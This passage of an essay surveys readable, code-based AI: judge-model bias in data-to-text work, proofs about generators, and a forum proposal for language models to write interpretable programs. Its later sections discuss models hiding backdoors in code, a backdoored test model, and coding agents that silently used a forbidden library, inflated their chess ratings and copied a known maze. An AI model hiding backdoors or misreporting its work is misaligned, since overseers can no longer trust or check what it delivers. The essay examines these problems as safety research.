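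The limit applies only to texts of the kind in the sample. Random sampling also isn't the best way to find faults in rules, because a template that produces one text in 200 has about a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. Reading at least one text from every template is more efficient. A builder who also wants an error rate for the whole generator can draw a separate random sample.

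### Using the same judge twice

Reading thousands of texts takes a lot of work, which a language model can do instead. Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 for this at two stages. During construction, it decided whether each program's texts were acceptable, whichever model had written the code. It also graded the finished programs.

If 100 of 1,000 draft texts are faulty and the judge misses 20 of them, the builder will repair only the other 80. A consistent judge will miss the same 20 again, so the reported error rate will be zero when the true rate is 2%. A second judge that also missed one fault in five, but independently of the first, would find about 16 of the 20. In practice, two language models are likely to miss some of the same faults, so the second would find fewer.

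Using one judge during construction made sense because some models are stricter than others, and Lango and Dušek wanted to compare the teacher models fairly. But they could have used a different model for the final grading. Instead, the same judge graded both programs that had been selected using its judgments and texts that it had written itself, which could have biased the scores in favor of either.

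The human evaluation suggests that using Llama 3.3 as the judge didn't help the programs' scores much on WebNLG. The judge reported more omissions and additions in the texts by GPT-4.1's programs than the experts found in their sample, so if anything it was too strict. But the experts read no texts from the GEM sets or OpenDialKG, where the figures for grammar, additions and omissions come from Llama 3.3 alone.

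The tests have a related weakness, because a language model invented them and may have made the same assumptions as the model that wrote the code, for instance about date formats. Eida and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their work, where each model wrote both the statements and the code that checked them.

In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek consider automatic measures of faithfulness, including model judges, to be of limited reliability, especially for statements that require inference. A builder can test how reliable a judge is for a particular task by planting errors. For example, one could take 200 correct restaurant descriptions, change the food in 50 and the area in another 50, then count how many of the 100 errors the judge catches and how many of the 100 unchanged descriptions it rejects. Ordinary code should do whatever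 checks it can, such as looking for missing values, because its mistakes are unlikely to coincide with the judge's.

### What a proof could cover

Testing samples the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. If the list of inputs is finite, running the program on every one amounts to a proof. If the program accepts any name, we can't run them all, so we have to reason from how the program works. The small program copies the name without examining it, so whatever holds for one name holds for all of them. Its treatment of the food depends only on the first letter, so it's enough to check one food for each first letter.

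A builder could prove that such a program never crashes, always finishes, includes every value exactly once, and takes all other words from a fixed list. The proof for "exactly once" would fail at first, because the program loses facts when a predicate occurs twice. To repair the proof, the builder would have to add a condition on the input, and discovering that condition may be more useful than the proof itself. The condition could be, for example, "all triples have the same subject and no predicate is repeated", and the program would have to reject any input that breaks it.

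Checking the program's fixed words isn't enough to prove that some content never appears, because restaurant names can contain it. The builder can confirm that "best" isn't among the fixed words, but a restaurant might be called Best Burgers in Town. The specification would need an exception for names, or the program would have to reject restaurants with such names.

No proof about the code can establish that the record is true, or that "near" is a fair description of a hotel two kilometres away. Fluency can't be proved either, because nobody has found a list of conditions that all fluent texts meet and all clumsy ones fail. People can still recognise fluent text fairly consistently. Lango and Dušek's experts answered questions that included one about fluency, and their average agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

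Partial conditions are easy to write, but each one excludes one kind of bad text and leaves others. A grammar checker can flag suspicious sentences, although Reiter notes that no such tool is fully accurate and recommends that a person review what it flags. The five short sentences that each begin with "Aromi" would pass a grammar check. Limiting the name to two mentions would rule them out, but a generator could meet that limit by using an "it" that seems to refer to the hotel.

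If a generator is small, readers can approve every pattern and don't need a definition. The small program has eleven patterns, which readers can approve in a few minutes. A program with ten optional messages has more than a thousand combinations, even ignoring their order, so readers can approve only a sample.

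## Writing more capable AI systems as readable code

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, proposes that language models should write AI systems as readable code. These systems would be far more capable than a program that describes restaurants, and people would use them in place of the language models.

### The argument

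People can sometimes trust a result without trusting whoever produced it. Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. But we can trust a chess move only if we trust the player or are good at chess ourselves. Much of what people want from AI, such as engineering or business decisions, is more like the chess move.

The post's argument then goes as follows:

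1. To trust a neural network's answer, we can check the answer, check the network, or trust the training that produced the network.
2. Checking every answer defeats the purpose of automation, and the other two are hard.
3. The network could instead write a program that people can read, and the program could give the answers.
4. People who have checked the program can trust its answers without trusting the network.

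The post uses medical advice as an example. Training and testing can make a language model unlikely to recommend homeopathy, but nobody can test every input. An expert system reaches its advice through explicit rules, so it might be possible to show that no input leads it to recommend homeopathy. The author thought GPT-4 could already write a decent system of this kind with a little guidance.

This guarantee doesn't require readable rules. If a neural network could only choose from a fixed list of treatments, as BART chooses among TempLM's templates, leaving homeopathy off the list would be enough. Readable rules are more useful for questions that a list can't answer, such as why two patients with chest pain get different treatments.

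The program doesn't have to work like the model that wrote it. The author also accepts some loss of performance, provided it isn't too large.

Another participant in the discussion compared explaining an existing neural network with producing and explaining a program that does the same job about as well. The second task is no harder, because an explained network would itself count as such a program. It may be much easier, since the writer can choose a design that is simple to explain.

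The author also argues that if no readable program could do a chief executive's job, then nobody could fully explain a neural network that did it. This is a fair reply to people who expect to explain neural networks completely, but it gives no reason to think that such a program exists. Partial explanations of a network can also be useful without amounting to a program.

### Whether a model could write such a program

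A commenter called Beren objected that writing the code for a general AI probably requires a general AI, especially as a weaker model's training data contain no examples of such code. The author agreed, but replied that the aim is to get a system people can trust, not to avoid building general AI.

Beren also thought readable general AI might be much harder to build than neural AI, because every example of intelligence so far, whether a brain or a neural network, is a large, messy mass of optimised computation. The author conceded that this is probably true to some extent, but repeated that explaining neural networks would then fail too.

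On narrower tasks, a model can write a program that performs much better than the model itself. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best language model, OpenAI's o3, was rated about 758 when it chose the moves itself. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that the best chess programs written by coding agents reached 1900 to 2100. The ratings come from different tests, and newer models may play better than o3 did, but the gap is very large. Chess is also a favourable case because programmers have published chess programs for decades, while Beren's point was that no such examples exist for general AI.

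### Whether more labour is enough

Another commenter doubted that expert systems would be reliable even on small tasks, because interesting tasks have so many edge cases. The commenter expected a neural network with a billion weights, trained on GPT-4's examples, to be more robust at tasks like paraphrasing.

The author had no counterexample but argued that the main problem with expert systems is how much work they take to build. IBM's Watson took a large team of experts four years to build, and the author guessed that one person could now get similar performance in an afternoon by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model. But a fleet of language models could spend "1,000 subjective years" on a readable system over one weekend. That would take about 180,000 copies working nonstop at human speed.

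Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) makes the same case from experience. Weng argues that rules were often good enough but took too much work to maintain, since each repair tended to break something else, and that coding agents change this. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a program for the video game Breakout that contained no neural network. Its score rose from 387 to 507, then 839, and then 864, the maximum. A program for a simulated four-legged robot scored over 6,000, about what neural networks usually score. But that program tests possible movements in a copy of the physics simulator before each step, which a real robot couldn't do as exactly.

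The broadest test is *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), which covers 27 tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, playing Pong and making simulated robots walk. For each task, a language model starts with a weak but working program. The model can read what inputs the program receives, which actions it may take and how the scoring works. It repeatedly edits the program, runs it and examines the results. The best version from these development runs then goes through separate test runs without the language model.

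Scores run from 0 to 1, and each task has one fixed result that counts as 0 and another that counts as 1. The starting programs averaged 0.204. The table compares two of the ten language models with PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error. In "continuous" tasks, the program sets quantities such as the force on a joint, while in "discrete" tasks it picks from a short list of actions.

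| Method | Continuous (16 tasks) | Discrete (11 tasks) | All 27 | Time to build | Time for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 23 hours | 96 seconds |
| Programs by Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.388 | 0.696 | 0.513 | 9.6 hours | 55 seconds |
| PPO | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.656 | 5.1 hours | 147 seconds |

Five of the ten language models beat PPO. The programs ran on an ordinary processor, while PPO's networks used a graphics card. The language model GLM-5.3 could also balance the pole by choosing every push itself, but one successful 500-step attempt took more than nine hours.

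PPO was a fairly weak baseline, because its networks were small and each trained only once, for at most a million steps. On the continuous tasks, Claude's lead was only 0.03. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) compared programs by Gemini 3 Pro with the best of several learning methods for each task. The programs did at least as well in 15 of 19 tasks, but did worse on simulated robots controlled through the force on each joint. The learning methods there included SAC and TD3, which Zheng, Ren and He didn't test.

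The results also suggest that extra work soon brings diminishing returns, and it mattered far less than the choice of model. When GLM-5.3 made five separate attempts at each task and kept the best program, building the programs took about ten times as long, but the overall score rose only from 0.718 to 0.746. On average, the first successful change to a program produced 69% of its total improvement.

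### How control tasks differ from writing

Most of these tasks, like data-to-text, have a fixed list of inputs. A pole-balancing program always receives the same few measurements, just as a program that describes restaurants always receives the same fields. Neither program needs general knowledge of the world or has to work out what a user meant.

Control programs, though, output an action or a few numbers rather than language, so they have no facts to arrange into sentences and no reader who might find the result stiff. They also get an automatic score after every run, which makes it easy to tell whether an edit helped. A text generator has to rely on people, a model judge or an imperfect formula to measure that. A small error in control is often harmless because the program can correct the pole's angle a moment later, but a sentence that gives the wrong cuisine stays wrong. We therefore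 can't infer much from a score of 0.728 about how well such programs could write.

The tasks also avoid most of the difficulty of perception, since someone has already turned the scene into measurements. Weng can't imagine pure Python code that recognises the objects in ordinary photographs. Even handwritten digits are difficult. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit is right 82% of the time. A small trained network is right 97% of the time, so the readable program makes about six times as many errors. A better program could narrow the gap, but many users wouldn't accept that much loss of accuracy.

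### Readable lines in an unreadable program

Several people in the discussion worried that a program could be readable line by line and still make no sense as a whole. For example, a strong chess program might favour some odd feature of a position, and the only explanation would be that positions with that feature tend to win.

The author didn't see this as a problem if people can understand the advice itself. "Start a maze from the end" is useful even to someone who can't justify it, and a large collection of such heuristics would be acceptable if people could understand each one. The participant who raised the chess example was unsure what "understand" has to mean here, and suggested that for safety it may be enough to see that a heuristic does nothing dangerous.

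One rule in Weng's Breakout program applies once the score reaches 432, the ball is low and the last move was to the right. The program then treats the paddle as being two pixels further right than it appears. Each part of the rule is clear, but its purpose isn't obvious without Weng's notes, which explain that the paddle responds one step late. This hardly matters in a video game, but in a medical system with thousands of similar corrections, a reader would struggle to tell which ones were safe to remove or how two of them might interact. Weng warns that a system that only gains rules eventually becomes one nobody dares change, and recommends regularly merging patches into simpler rules.

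*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that decide which job to do next. One of their rules gives priority to the job with the most work left if a weighted sum of five quantities is above zero. For example, the sum adds 1.20 times a measure of the available operations and subtracts 1.84 times a measure of how much their durations vary. The arithmetic is easy, but few people could predict the result at a glance. The paper calls such programs human-readable but leaves studies with people to future work. Chen and colleagues' readers did badly with flowcharts that used only four or five facts, so people may not be able to follow these programs either. Zheng, Ren and He also describe their programs' logic as interpretable, but they measured only scores and speed.

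*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies* (2023) offers a cheap substitute for human studies. One language model explains a program in words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. If the rebuilt program matches the original, the original counts as interpretable. This test could reveal badly tangled code, but it measures how interpretable a program is to language models rather than to people. As the models improve, programs that no person could follow may well pass the test.

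One compromise is to keep part of the system neural. The participant with the chess example suggested using ordinary code to search through possible moves and a neural network to evaluate each position. Language models could also write, say, 1,000 small functions that detect features such as a pair of bishops, so that a smaller network would be enough. The author agreed that some opaque parts would probably be necessary. *Sable 1.6*, a hobbyist's chess program built with AI help, combines search and a network this way, and its developer estimates its rating at about 3,200. That is more than 1,000 points above the best programs in the study of coding agents, though the ratings may not be comparable. The drawback of this design is that the network produces the evaluations people would most like to have explained.

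### Faults that nobody notices

The model that writes the program might also leave faults in it, by accident or on purpose. The author concedes that the proposal works only if the model will write code without hiding an undetectable backdoor, which is code that behaves badly only when a secret trigger appears. The author expects getting a model to do this to be easier than making a fully independent AI agent safe, because writing software is a short-term task that doesn't require lasting goals.

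This is plausible for a 168-line text generator but less so for a project of 1,000 subjective years, unless the work can be divided into many small jobs that people check separately.

Coding agents already make mistakes that their users could easily miss. In the study of chess programs, one agent was supposed to write its program in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but the program silently relied on an existing Python chess library. Most agents also overestimated their programs' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that one of Gemini's programs contained a maze layout from public documentation, so they switched to a new maze.

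Readable code at least makes this kind of fault possible to find. Zheng, Ren and He banned imported libraries, file access and tables of memorised answers, and a script can search the code for imports. Faults in a neural network's weights are much harder to identify. Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. When they spread the bad examples throughout training, Astra identified the faulty model in all ten runs but never found the keyword.

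In readable code, a trigger has to be somewhere in the text, though a clever author could disguise it, for instance by having the program calculate it from harmless-looking numbers. A direct test of the proposal would be to plant a backdoor in readable code and see whether people find it, which none of these studies did.

### Programs recovered from trained networks

Other researchers try to recover a program from a network that already works. This is harder than what the proposal requires, because a newly written program doesn't have to use the network's method, but success would show that at least some networks contain readable programs. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents an automatic method for turning simple algorithms learned by neural networks into Python.

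Huang and colleagues show that a recovered program can be much smaller than a literal translation. They trained two transformers to find the most common character in a string. The literal translations were 56 lines for the smaller transformer and more than 16 million for the larger one, but their method reduced both to three lines. On a set of artificial languages, the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 transformers that could handle longer strings than those in training.

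Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with real language models, including GPT-2 and a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. They recorded how strongly each attention head connects each word to the earlier words, then had another language model write a Python function that predicts these connections from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real head:

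overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the head's weight for each pair of words and Â is the function's prediction of that weight. If a head gives two earlier words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the function predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

The 1,664 functions cost about $150 in total. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with functions, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%.

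This is at most a partial translation. Many of the functions mostly connect every word to the first one, and in TinyLlama, one of the models, removing up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting function was one written for a different head, which resembles the problem with Nguyen's best-fitting rules. A function also determines only which words a head draws on, while the network's weights still determine what information the head takes from them and what the model does with it.

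The most exact recovery is of a network whose weights were written rather than trained. Goworek and colleagues had Astra, without running any code, write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the network back into Python. They could analyse its weights but not run it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

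That worked because the network was already effectively a program. Astra had given only 815 of the weights nonzero values, while ordinary training changes nearly all of them. When Astra wrote the weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious set of rules, the network was right only about 50% of the time.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, because its training data are so varied. But they think a language model might contain small readable programs for particular jobs, such as copying a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.
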